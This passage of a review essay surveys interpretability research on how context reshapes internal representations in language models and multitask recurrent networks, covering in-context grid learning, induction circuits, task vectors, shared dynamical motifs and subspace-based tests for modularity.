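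Hu and colleagues' conclusion that no single direction dominates the field is true of the differences between words, but the words also have a good deal in common. An arrow at 38 degrees to the average has 62 per cent of its squared length along it, and one at 50 degrees has 41 per cent. The 7 to 15 per cent figure excludes this common part because the method subtracts the average before looking for axes. Each context therefore shifts all words substantially in a shared direction, with an additional shift specific to each word. This fits the researchers' description of steering with a single vector as a useful approximation.

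The individual part is at least partly systematic. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, with rank correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. Concrete words, such as "carpet", stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones, such as "belief" (rank correlations between −0.21 and −0.41), but concreteness had no consistent relation to how far a word moved. Even the strongest of these correlations leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in rank unexplained.

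The researchers also compared displacement fields across 23 models from six families. They used Qwen2.5-32B as the reference model, which had the highest score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Among the 16 other models with an MMLU score, those that scored higher tended to have fields more like the reference model's (r = 0.78). Size was a weaker predictor (r = 0.31, not statistically significant). The researchers caution that more capable models may also have had better training data.

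The researchers also ran a stricter test of whether one model's displacements could predict another's. They set aside a fifth of the words and predicted each one's displacement in the target model as a weighted average of the other words' displacements there. Words that moved in a similar direction to the missing word in the source model got more weight. So if "carpet" moves like "blanket" in the source model, the method predicts that it will do so in the target. With Qwen2.5-7B as the source and Llama 3.1-8B, Ministral 3-8B and Gemma 2-9B as targets, this predicted both the length of a displacement and the word-specific part of its direction clearly better than shuffled weights did. The test covered four of the six model families and used only one source model.

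Some of the shared displacement may have nothing to do with meaning. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) used random text as a control and showed that most of the change in representations from adding examples to a prompt came from the prompt's length, while the rest carried task information. Hu and colleagues' prompts also differ in length, though this wouldn't easily explain why the same words move alike in different models. A bigger limitation is that they didn't alter the displacements to see whether the model's output changed, so their results show that the movement is organised but not that it is part of the computation.

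In an earlier study, *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026), the same three researchers examined what stays constant when context shifts a concept's representation. They recorded representations of the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic and other numerical tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20 per cent of the variance in another, so the tasks largely occupied different subspaces. Even so, linear mappings could align most pairs of tasks, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.90.

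Such correlations can be high by chance when there are few data points. The researchers got stronger evidence by trying to align the tasks' arrangements using only shifts, rotations and rescaling. The average mismatch was 0.010, compared with at least 0.077 when they shuffled the numbers. This result partly supports both views. A modular network might well keep its tasks in separate subspaces, but the numbers are arranged in much the same way in each one.

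### Words that rearrange to match a grid

A prompt can also give words a new arrangement. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a long sequence by stepping repeatedly from a word to a random neighbour, and gave it to Llama 3.1-8B. The model had to predict a valid next word from the sequence, without seeing the grid.

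The researchers averaged each word's recent representations at a late layer and plotted the averages along their two main axes of variation. As the sequence grew to about 1,400 words, the plot came to look like the grid. Rings and hexagonal lattices gave similar results, as did other models. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" belonged on opposite sides, and their representations went from close together in layer 6 to nearly opposite by layer 26. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that, for similar grids, context can also straighten the path that representations follow from token to token.

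To measure the rearrangement, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average representation of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as the representations of neighbouring words move closer together. It would also fall if all the representations collapsed to one point, so the researchers repeated the measurement on standardised representations and got similar but noisier results. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. The researchers took this to mean that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to make valid predictions.

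When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, context added a new arrangement without erasing the one based on the words' original meanings. The two main axes still showed the usual order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, with enough context the model followed the new ring.

### The induction-circuit reply

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model doesn't need a map of the grid. An induction circuit, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information from each token to the next. Induction heads use this information to find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve what came after them. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier,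 the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears, which is always a valid step on a random walk.

Arditi tested this by removing heads from Llama 3.1-8B, whose accuracy after a long walk was about 0.90. Removing 32 induction heads lowered it to about 0.40, and removing 32 previous-token heads lowered it to about 0.30, while removing 32 random heads lowered it only to about 0.85. The plots still showed the grid without the induction heads, but not without the previous-token heads.

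A simple model shows how previous-token heads could produce a grid. Start with a random vector eᵢ for each word and add the average of its neighbours' vectors:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of word i

Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal, so at first every pair of words has a cosine similarity near 0. Two adjacent words in the middle of the grid have four neighbours each, so after mixing, each contains a quarter of the other's vector and their similarity rises to about 0.4. Diagonal pairs in the middle share two neighbours and end up at about 0.1. Pairs that are neither adjacent nor share a neighbour stay near 0. Plotting the mixed vectors along their two main axes recovers the grid. The real model's activations show signs of this mixing. For example, when "math" comes straight after "plane", its representation tends to lie between the averages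 for the two words.

Arditi acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the grid appears late, since previous-token heads are active from the start. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a partial answer in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They assumed that attention follows fixed patterns, a generalised form of what induction heads do. These patterns accounted for more than 70 per cent of the attention connections they checked in real models. They then proved that a simplified transformer with such patterns develops the graph's geometry. At position k, a word's vector is within a constant times 1/√k of its eventual value, and each further layer of mixing smooths out differences between neighbours. This explains why the grid should sharpen with more context, but not why it should appear suddenly.

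The circuit explanation accounts for the geometric finding without refuting it. The words' representations do move, and previous-token heads are a good candidate for the cause. Arditi disputes Park and colleagues' claim about what the grid is for. If the model works by copying, the grid could be a by-product that the rest of the model doesn't use.

### Whether the model uses the grid

Park and colleagues had run a preliminary test of this by changing a word's coordinates along the two main axes to match another word's. After this change, the model's top prediction on the grid was a neighbour of the other word 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without it. They conclude only that these axes have some causal role.

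*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) reports that removing the three-dimensional subspace that contained the grid lowered accuracy from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Removing 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to 28 per cent, and removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20 per cent, close to the 18.8 per cent expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help with the task.

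Both experiments have the same weakness, because the directions that display the grid also help distinguish the 16 words. Giving "apple" the coordinates of "sand" may simply make the model treat it as "sand", and removing the subspace may remove information about which word is present. A random subspace is a weak control because three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain almost no information about the words. A better control would remove directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't display the grid.

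Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words. Both shapes appeared in separate subspaces of the model's representations. The researchers would expect copying alone to produce a single blend. They also transplanted the vector at the final position of a grid prompt into a ring prompt. At late layers, this almost fully transferred the model's preference for grid neighbours. They conclude that the model infers the overall structure as well as copying.

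Kowalyshyn and colleagues' evidence that the model infers the structure is not strong. By a late layer, the final vector already contains much of the model's prediction, so transplanting it would carry the prediction over regardless of how the model reached it. They also argue that the geometry comes to match the ring as context grows, but their version of Dirichlet energy, which should fall if this happens, rose slightly from 0.785 to 0.828.

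The clearest evidence against the map being useful to the model comes from Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation inert in a given context if a researcher can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. In one experiment, four open-weight models either continued a walk directly or read it in a user's message and then answered, with a few formatting tokens in between. The representations matched the underlying structure about equally well in both cases, but the models reliably predicted a valid next word only when they continued the walk directly. The induction account can explain this, because a simple induction circuit looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and after the formatting tokens the current token is no longer the last word of the walk.

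In another experiment, the models saw a walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it. On a four-by-four grid they applied the rule correctly about 40 per cent of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. The grid was also less distinct in the models' representations of the words when they appeared in the examples than when they appeared in the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the arrangement is largely inert outside the walk that produced it. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

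### Units that may compute relations

Context may also affect what a single unit does. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that a unit that responds to several features may be computing a relation between them, rather than storing them together to save space, as the superposition account holds. A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" could represent that lateness is fashionable at a party, although it would be a problem at a meeting.

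Adding up the features can't represent this, because "late" would contribute the same amount in both cases, but a nonlinear unit can. If "late" and "party" each have the value 1 when present and 0 otherwise, then ReLU(late + party − 1) is active only when both are present. The two accounts therefore differ on what happens when features occur together. If the unit only stores the features, they interfere with each other, but if it computes a relation between them, this is when its output is useful.

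Claflin tested the idea on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B by training an SAE together with components that combine its features, some linearly and others by multiplying pairs. The full system reconstructed the activations with 41 per cent less error than an ordinary SAE, and its reconstructions distorted the model's predictions 51.9 per cent less. But the linear components alone reduced this distortion by 50.9 per cent, so the products, the only part that could express a relation of this kind, added one percentage point.

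Claflin also adjusted one of the learned combinations and measured the effect on the model's scores for words that differed in formality and emotion. The effects of the two properties were not additive (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence, because Claflin had picked the combination out of 7,500 for its sensitivity to these properties. The result is also hard to interpret, because the combinations responded most strongly to punctuation and words like "that". Because all of these features come from a learned dictionary, the experiments don't directly show what any single neuron computes.

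The general idea is still plausible, because a network has to combine features somewhere. In Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition, for example, three subcomponents together detect phrases such as "there is". But those subcomponents are separable parts of the weights, so a network can compute a relation and still be modular.

### Fixed machinery and changing inputs

The main objection to the geometric view is that fixed mechanisms can produce a changing geometry when their inputs change. This is correct, since a transformer's weights don't change while it reads a prompt. A change in geometry is not by itself evidence against modules, as the two-cue network showed.

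Researchers can sometimes identify the circuit that produces context-dependent representations. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) used causal interventions to trace how Gemma-2 2B learns a task from examples in its prompt. Its lower layers build a representation of each example that depends on the examples before it, and the model then combines these representations to infer the task. These representations are part of the computation, whereas on Arditi's account the grid is not.

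Defenders of the geometric view can reply that a list of parts is still not enough. The same previous-token heads can help produce a grid or a ring, depending on the prompt, so predicting the shape also requires knowing what the heads do to their inputs. In the grid task, the rule is simple, and once researchers know it, the geometry adds little. Where nobody has such a rule, geometry may be more useful. Hu and colleagues predicted displacements from one model to another without identifying a circuit in either, and Goodfire's researchers needed to know the curve to steer the car properly.

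This reply supports studying geometry alongside circuits, but not the stronger claim that a network has one shared representation with no separable parts. To show that, researchers would have to remove many different parts and find that the damage always spread to unrelated functions. None of these geometric studies tried this, and the separate subspaces for different number tasks suggest that some selective damage might be possible.

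## The case that context recombines reusable parts

In the third view, context combines reusable parts. Most parts perform a step that several tasks share, such as remembering a direction, rather than a whole task. If this is right, removing a part should impair every task that includes its step but not the others. A network that already has the necessary parts should also learn a new combination of them quickly.

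Reuse is a different property from specialisation. A network that devoted a separate group of units to each task would have specialised units but no reuse. A network could also reuse steps without specialised units, if each step had its own subspace.

### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

Much of the evidence for reuse comes from small recurrent networks. A recurrent network's state is its vector of activity at a given moment, which depends on both the current input and the previous state. In 2019, a team based mainly at New York University trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks, most of them commonly used in research on monkeys.

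On every trial, the network receives a fixation signal, which means it must wait to respond, and a rule cue that identifies the task. It also receives stimuli in two modalities, which could stand for motion and colour. Stimuli and responses are directions on a circle. In the Go task, the network responds in the direction of the stimulus, and in the Anti task it responds in the opposite direction. In delayed versions, it must remember the direction for a while. In other tasks, it picks the stronger of two stimuli or judges whether two stimuli match.

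The researchers wanted a measure of each unit's involvement that would work for any task. They used the task variance, TV, which is how much the unit's response varies across the stimuli in a task when there is no noise. A unit with zero variance carries no information about the stimulus. To compare tasks A and B, they calculated the fractional task variance:

FTV(A, B) = (TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B))

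A value of 1 means that the unit responds to the stimulus only in task A, −1 means only in task B, and 0 means equally in both. If the units' values cluster near 1 and −1, the network uses separate units for the two tasks. If they cluster near 0, it uses the same units for both.

In a typical network, the units formed about 15 clusters, each involved in a different set of tasks. Two of the decision tasks show how the clusters worked together. In both, the network receives stimuli in two modalities, and the rule cue determines which modality counts. Most units fell into three groups. When the researchers silenced the group for modality 1, the network failed the task that depends on modality 1 but still performed the others. Silencing the group for modality 2 made it fail the other task. Silencing the third group, which responded equally in both tasks, impaired performance on all the decision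 tasks.

The wiring explained this pattern. Both modality groups fed the shared group, which made the decision. The rule cue for modality 2 silenced the modality 1 group through strong negative connections, much as the cue in the two-cue network subtracts 1 from the irrelevant input. In this network, context therefore selects which of the two modality-specific parts drives the shared one.

Clusters did not appear in every network. The team trained 256 networks with different settings, and the choice of activation function had the largest effect on clustering. More than 80 per cent of the networks that used ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those that used tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, or a rectified version of it had only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed. The researchers could not explain the difference.

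Trained networks could also perform some tasks when given combinations of rule cues that had never occurred in training. A network given Anti + (Delayed Go − Go) performed the Delayed Anti task well, as if the difference between the two Go cues were an instruction to remember. Similar arithmetic failed for a task that involves matching stimuli, so the networks had learned only some of the relations between tasks.

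### Fixed points and dynamical motifs

Clusters show which units take part in which tasks, but not what the units do together. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, investigated this by treating similar networks as dynamical systems. Without noise, the state h changes according to

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b),

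where u is the input, W_rec and W_in hold the recurrent and input weights, b is a constant, σ is the activation function and τ sets the pace. While the input is constant, the current state alone determines where the network goes next.

A fixed point is a state at which the right-hand side is zero, so the network stays there until the input changes. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, the usual way to find fixed points by computer is to search for states that minimise ½‖F(h, u) − h‖², where F(h, u) is the state one step later. A stable fixed point is called an attractor because nearby states move towards it, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. An unstable fixed point is like the top of a ridge, where a small difference in position decides which way the ball rolls. This sensitivity is useful for making decisions.

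Fixed points can also form a ring. A state near a ring attractor moves onto the ring and stays where it lands, so its position can store an angle. Driscoll and colleagues call the dynamics around a set of fixed points a dynamical motif if those dynamics carry out a particular computation. Examples include rotations, decision boundaries and attractors that store memories.

In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction, stores it and responds in that direction once the fixation signal turns off. In a network trained only on this task, the stimulus pushes the network's state away from a central starting point. After the stimulus disappears, the state settles on a ring attractor. The ring lies at right angles to the directions in state space that drive the output, so the memory does not yet cause a response. When the fixation signal turns off, the ring tilts towards those directions,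 and the network responds.

To test whether the rings in the memory and response periods are two separate mechanisms, the researchers gave the network inputs between those of the two periods, (1 − α)u_memory + αu_response, and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They found an approximate ring attractor at every step and concluded that the network has one ring, which rotates. Here, context changes the geometry by moving a part that the network keeps using.

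Driscoll and colleagues then trained a network on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti. In MemoryAnti, the correct response is opposite to the stimulus. While the stimulus is present, the rule cue shifts an unstable fixed point, so the same stimulus sends the state to a different place in each task. Once the stimulus ends, the network uses the same ring in both tasks to store the direction of the response. Networks nearly ten times as large, with no noise, still shared motifs across tasks, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing.

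In networks trained on 15 tasks, several tasks that required remembering a direction shared a ring attractor. Two others, which required remembering only which half of the circle a stimulus was in, shared a pair of point attractors. DelayAnti, which requires a delayed response opposite to the stimulus, and ReactPro, which requires an immediate response towards it, did not share a fixed point. The relevant fixed point jumped between the two tasks instead of moving smoothly.

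The researchers acknowledge a limitation of the interpolation test. A smooth path between two fixed points is evidence that they belong to one motif, but a jump does not prove that they belong to two, because a different path between the inputs might have been smooth. The method also provides little information about tasks with continuously changing inputs.

Other work partly confirms the findings. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) reports a ring-like set of fixed points during the memory period of MemoryPro in another network trained on 15 tasks. But that network had a single stable fixed point when the fixation signal was off, so the ring may not always persist into the response. Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, also found structured reuse of known motifs across tasks, using a method that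 doesn't depend on fixed points. The method calculates how a small push to the state at one moment changes the state at later moments.

### Removing motifs and learning new tasks

Driscoll and colleagues took a network trained on 15 tasks, clustered its units by their variance in each period of each task, such as the memory period, and then silenced individual clusters. Silencing one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. Without it, the network still processed the stimulus normally in MemoryPro, but the ring no longer tilted towards the output. Silencing a cluster involved in the Anti tasks left MemoryPro almost unchanged. Silencing the cluster for either of the two modalities disrupted the task that used that modality and spared the other, which is a double dissociation.

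These results fit the prediction that silencing units should impair steps shared between tasks rather than whole tasks. They are less conclusive about the link between motifs and particular units, because all six examples come from a single network, the threshold for dividing units into clusters was arbitrary, and for two of the motifs the researchers had to silence two neighbouring clusters together.

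The study also offers an explanation for why the activation function matters. Tanh networks had similar clusters, but these weren't aligned with individual units. A network needs to keep motifs that could interfere with each other in orthogonal subspaces. If activity can't be negative, two activity vectors are orthogonal only when no unit is active in both, so different motifs tend to use different units. With tanh, positive and negative products can cancel, so two vectors can be orthogonal even when every unit is active in both. Saha and colleagues likewise find modular subspaces in multitask recurrent networks without specialised units.

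To test whether networks can recombine motifs, Driscoll and colleagues trained them on DelayAnti and MemoryPro, which together contain the steps needed for MemoryAnti. They then froze all the weights and trained only a new rule cue, with one number per unit, for MemoryAnti. These networks learned the task about as quickly and as well as networks first trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks first trained on two tasks without an Anti step learned much more slowly, and some failed entirely.

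The comparison with other kinds of training matters because learning a task through the rule cue alone does not prove reuse. Some networks without an Anti motif eventually developed one when only the cue changed. The evidence for reuse is the faster learning, together with the smooth paths the researchers found between the fixed points of the new task and those of the old ones. Networks also learned two matching tasks with unusual motifs less well through a new cue than through full training, which fits this account.

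Driscoll and colleagues chose tasks with overlapping steps, and they suggest that the networks' organisation reflects the structure of the task set. Their experiments show that networks can learn to use this structure through ordinary training, but a network trained on tasks that overlap less neatly might have fewer reusable parts.

### Shared and separate subspaces in economic choice

In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) found a similar mixture of shared and task-specific parts in recurrent networks that learned by trial and error. The networks had separate excitatory and inhibitory units, as the brain does, and were rewarded for choosing the more valuable offer. In the standard task, they chose between different quantities of two goods. The risky task added probabilities, the bundles task offered combinations of goods, and the ternary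 task offered three goods. In the sequential task, the offers came one after the other, so the network had to remember the first.

Battista and colleagues trained 20 networks on all five tasks and compared the subspaces that the networks' activity occupied while the rule cue was on, before any offers appeared. The subspaces for the standard, risky, bundles and ternary tasks largely overlapped, while the subspace for the sequential task was nearly orthogonal to them. They conclude that the cue became largely redundant for the four similar tasks but still had to signal that the sequential task would require memory.

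With one cluster of units silenced, the networks did badly on the sequential task but could still do the others. Silencing a second cluster had the same effect on the ternary task, and silencing a third severely impaired all five tasks. So although the sequential task had its own subspace during the cue, it still relied on shared units. The circuit for comparing values was also similar in every task. Units favouring one option excited inhibitory units, which suppressed the units favouring the other.

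Networks also learned the ternary, bundles and sequential tasks faster after training on the standard task, and faster still after training on the standard task and then the risky one. This is weaker evidence for reuse than Driscoll and colleagues' experiment, because these networks weren't compared with networks that had first learned something irrelevant. So some of the advantage could come from general skills, such as waiting for the right moment to respond.

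Animal brains show signs of similar reuse. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) found that monkeys' brains represented information in the same subspaces across three related tasks. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (Osako, Buschman and Sur, 2025), mice learned to compare two tones separated by a delay and, after a second delay, to lick if the tones matched. A classifier trained to read the first tone from prefrontal activity during the first delay could also read the upcoming choice during the second, so the same subspace apparently held two kinds of memory.

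### Networks that learned the same function twice

Earlier experiments had suggested that networks don't reuse their parts. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for parts among individual weights. They trained a network, froze it and trained a mask that either kept or removed each weight. They trained the mask to preserve performance on one chosen function, with a penalty that favored removing every weight the function didn't need. The surviving weights are the module for that function. Inverting the mask removes the module and keeps the rest of the network.

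In one experiment, networks had to output both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A single adder could have served for both, but the networks learned two. The results for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, were almost perfect:

| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Module for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except the module for a + b | 2% | 100% |
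| Module for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except the module for c + d | 99% | 2% |

This is a double dissociation between two copies of the same function, so the network is modular but duplicates work. But when networks had to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, they shared many weights near the input and output and fewer in the middle. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves a network than on whether the functions are similar.

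Their explanation is that routing is hard to learn. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to bring c and d to the place where the adder takes a and b as input, in the same format, and then send the result to a different output. Ordinary weights have to move and transform the information at the same time, so learning a second adder may be easier.

The researchers found a related problem with SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into actions. They trained networks on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. This subset still contained every rule needed for the other commands, but the masked networks did badly on combinations such as "jump twice". This suggests that the original networks used weights specific to those combinations. But a mask could also produce this result by cutting the connection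 between "jump" and a shared mechanism for "twice", so the result doesn't entirely rule out reuse.

Later work has narrowed this conclusion. Driscoll and colleagues' tasks all have the same input and output channels, which avoids most of the routing problem and may be why their networks shared motifs even with many spare units. But shared channels can't be the whole explanation, because DelayAnti and ReactPro have them too and apparently share no motif.

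In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied weight masks to larger vision models and a small language model, BERT-Small. In one task, a model had to find the odd one out among four images, where the other three each showed one shape inside another and touching it. They looked for one subnetwork that detected "inside" and another that detected "touching", and tested whether removing one would spare the other. Many models had such subnetworks, although the separation was usually imperfect, and pretraining made it more consistent in the language model. These results show that models can break a task into steps, but not that a model uses the same step in two places, which the networks with two adders had failed to do.

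Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, came closer to testing reuse. They trained small networks to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same inputs, with a penalty that pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. For each rule, they found a subnetwork that preserved most of the performance on that rule and did worse on the others. They then connected subnetworks along new pathways and reproduced a(a + b) without retraining. The parts were reusable, but the researchers chose how to connect them, and the original network had already learned the combined rule. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) describes a model built with separate modules and a mechanism for choosing among them, so researchers don't have to do the routing.

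### Straighter paths in a language model

In a language model, the cue is often the text itself. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* compares how different kinds of prompt affect the path from one token's representation to the next in Gemma 2 27B, a model from Google. If x_k is the representation of token k at some layer, the step to the next token is v_k = x_(k+1) − x_k. The curvature at that point is the angle between two successive steps:

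c_k = arccos( (v_(k+1) · v_k) / (‖v_(k+1)‖ ‖v_k‖) )

An angle of zero means the path continues in a straight line. If successive representations were equally long and at right angles to one another, the angle would be 120 degrees. The researchers define straightening as the average angle over a sequence at the first layer minus the average at a given layer. A straight path might help the model predict the next token, because the model could extend the line.

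In ordinary stories, straightening was strongest in the middle layers, and shuffling the words greatly reduced it. The researchers also used random walks on a grid of words, as Park and colleagues had done. As the walk grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the paths became straighter and the gap between the model's scores for valid and invalid next words widened in favor of the valid ones. Across five context lengths, the correlation between straightening and this gap was 0.87. This correlation rests on only five averages, and any two quantities that grow with context would be correlated.

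Another experiment makes simple copying a less likely explanation. Each position on a hidden grid had four related words, such as four animals, and the model saw one of them at random on each visit. The researchers left out certain pairs of words from neighbouring positions. When these pairs appeared later, the model still favoured them, and its representations followed straighter paths through them than early in the context. A circuit that copies what followed similar words, not just identical ones, might produce the same results.

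The results differed for few-shot prompts, which give several examples of a task before a new question. When the examples paired countries with their capitals, the path became straighter over the fixed formatting between question and answer, but not over the answer itself. Other few-shot tasks showed no consistent straightening over the answer. With riddles, paths through the answer became less straight after eight examples. The researchers infer that the model works like a Swiss Army knife, with context selecting the strategy that suits the task.

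### Whether different geometry means a different mechanism

The inference about strategies is plausible, but the measurements don't establish it, and the researchers say they made no causal interventions. As with the word grids, a change in geometry may reflect only a change in input. A random walk moves between neighbours on a fixed grid, while a few-shot prompt jumps from a country to some formatting and then to a city, so even a single mechanism would probably produce paths of different shapes.

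The recurrent networks provide clearer examples. The ring attractor changes orientation between the memory and response periods, but interpolation suggests that it is a single mechanism. In the economic-choice networks, the sequential task has a nearly orthogonal subspace during the cue but depends on the same shared cluster as the other four tasks. Someone who measured only the angles between subspaces could easily miss this. Differences in weights can mislead similarly. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* cites work in which recurrent networks trained separately on the same task had quite different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points.

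A difference in geometry can still be a good reason to look for a difference in mechanism. In a language model, the next step would be to remove the attention heads that support predictions on the grid and test whether few-shot answers become less accurate, as in studies of head reuse between tasks. The claim about separate strategies would be much stronger if each kind of task depended on heads that the other didn't need.

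### Task representations that appear when needed

There is causal evidence that context can put a language model into a state that makes it perform a particular task. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied task vectors in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. To obtain one, they gave a model several examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, and recorded its activations at the colon just before the next answer. They then inserted this vector at the same place in a prompt with no examples. The model often performed the task, so the vector works rather like a rule cue that the model computed from the examples.

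These vectors generally worked better when taken after the model had seen more examples. In 12 of 14 simple tasks, they improved roughly as much as the model itself did. In the other two, both counting tasks, vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the model's normal accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may require the model to track intermediate results, which a single vector might not capture.

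The researchers also compared where they could find a task vector with where a probe could identify the task. Probes identified it almost perfectly at all the formatting tokens they tested, including the "Q" before each question. But activations from most of these tokens had almost no effect when the researchers transferred them to the matching token of another prompt. Only activations from the colon before the answer worked reliably. The model therefore seems to carry information about the task throughout the prompt but to put it into a usable form only when it is about to answer. The division isn't absolute, since activations from some other tokens had a partial effect when inserted at that colon.

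For longer answers, a task vector may cover only part of what the model has to do. A single vector could often support the whole answer when the prompt required the same operation on three words, but it usually supported only the first operation when each word required a different one. Representations of the later operations formed at the commas between answers, though inserting activations at the commas alone did not fully restore those operations. Li and colleagues think the information is spread over several tokens, which their method of changing one token at one layer would miss.

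This is good evidence that context selects operations, and that a model can switch from one to the next within a single answer. It is less informative about how the operations are built, because the vector for antonyms could activate a mechanism that many tasks share or one used only for antonyms. The vectors for a single operation also differed somewhat depending on whether the operation appeared alone or as the first of several, although they led to the same answers.

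## Whether modules should be sought in neurons or in subspaces

The two-cue network passes every test for modules because each task happens to have its own unit. A small change removes this convenience without affecting what the network computes. Suppose a further layer takes the two hidden units and rotates their activity by 45 degrees:

r1 = (h1 + h2) / √2

r2 = (h2 − h1) / √2

The hidden vector for cue 1, (0.8, 0), becomes (0.57, −0.57), and the one for cue 2, (0, 0.3), becomes (0.21, 0.21). The readout, previously h1 + h2, becomes √2 × r1. The outputs are unchanged, but both units are now active under both cues.

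| Removed | Output under cue 1 | Output under cue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| First unit, r1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second unit, r2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Direction (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71) | 0.8 | 0 |

Removing the right directions still gives a perfect double dissociation, because those directions are the old units h1 and h2 in new coordinates. Someone who removed one unit at a time would instead conclude that the first unit alone does everything.

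The directions to remove are easy to calculate here. But in a trained network, researchers have to search for them, and a flexible enough search might find a separation that the network doesn't use.

### Permutations, rotations and invertible maps

Saha and colleagues search for a matrix Q that rewrites a representation h as z = Qh. They divide the new coordinates into three blocks: z_A for one function, z_B for another and z_res for everything else. They compare three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last.

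A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of whole neurons. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the space, which leaves distances and angles unchanged. It can recover the modules in the rotated two-cue network, where every permutation fails. An invertible matrix can stretch and shear the space as well, so it can give each function its own axis even when their directions aren't perpendicular. A rotation can't do this for directions 60 degrees apart, for example, because it preserves the angle between them. The researchers limit how unevenly the matrix may stretch the space, since it could otherwise magnify directions in which the representations barely vary.

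The three kinds of matrix are nested, because every permutation matrix is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible. The least flexible kind that separates two functions therefore indicates how the network arranges them.

Saha and colleagues train Q in two ways. Their recurrent networks have explicit tasks, so they train a linear readout from each block to give the correct responses for its task, and adjust Q at the same time. For pretrained vision and language models, they use pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. For block A, they minimise the average of

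L_A = −log [ exp(sim(z_A(x), z_A(x⁺))/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z_A(x), z_A(x⁻))/τ) ],

where x⁺ is a partner that shares property A with the input x, the sum runs over other inputs x⁻, sim measures similarity and τ is a constant. The loss falls as x gets closer to its partner than to the other inputs. Block B has a matching loss, with partners that share property B.

In the recurrent networks, the researchers then test the blocks by ablation. At every time step they compute z, set one block to zero, convert the result back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. They summarise the damage in a double dissociation index:

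DDI = (smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy) − (larger of the two unintended drops)

A negative result counts as zero.

### Results in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 cognitive tasks based on those of the New York University team. They mainly compare the Anti task with a two-stimulus decision task that shares little computation with it. The table gives the dissociation index for networks with each of the two activation functions.

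| How the researchers chose the parts | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

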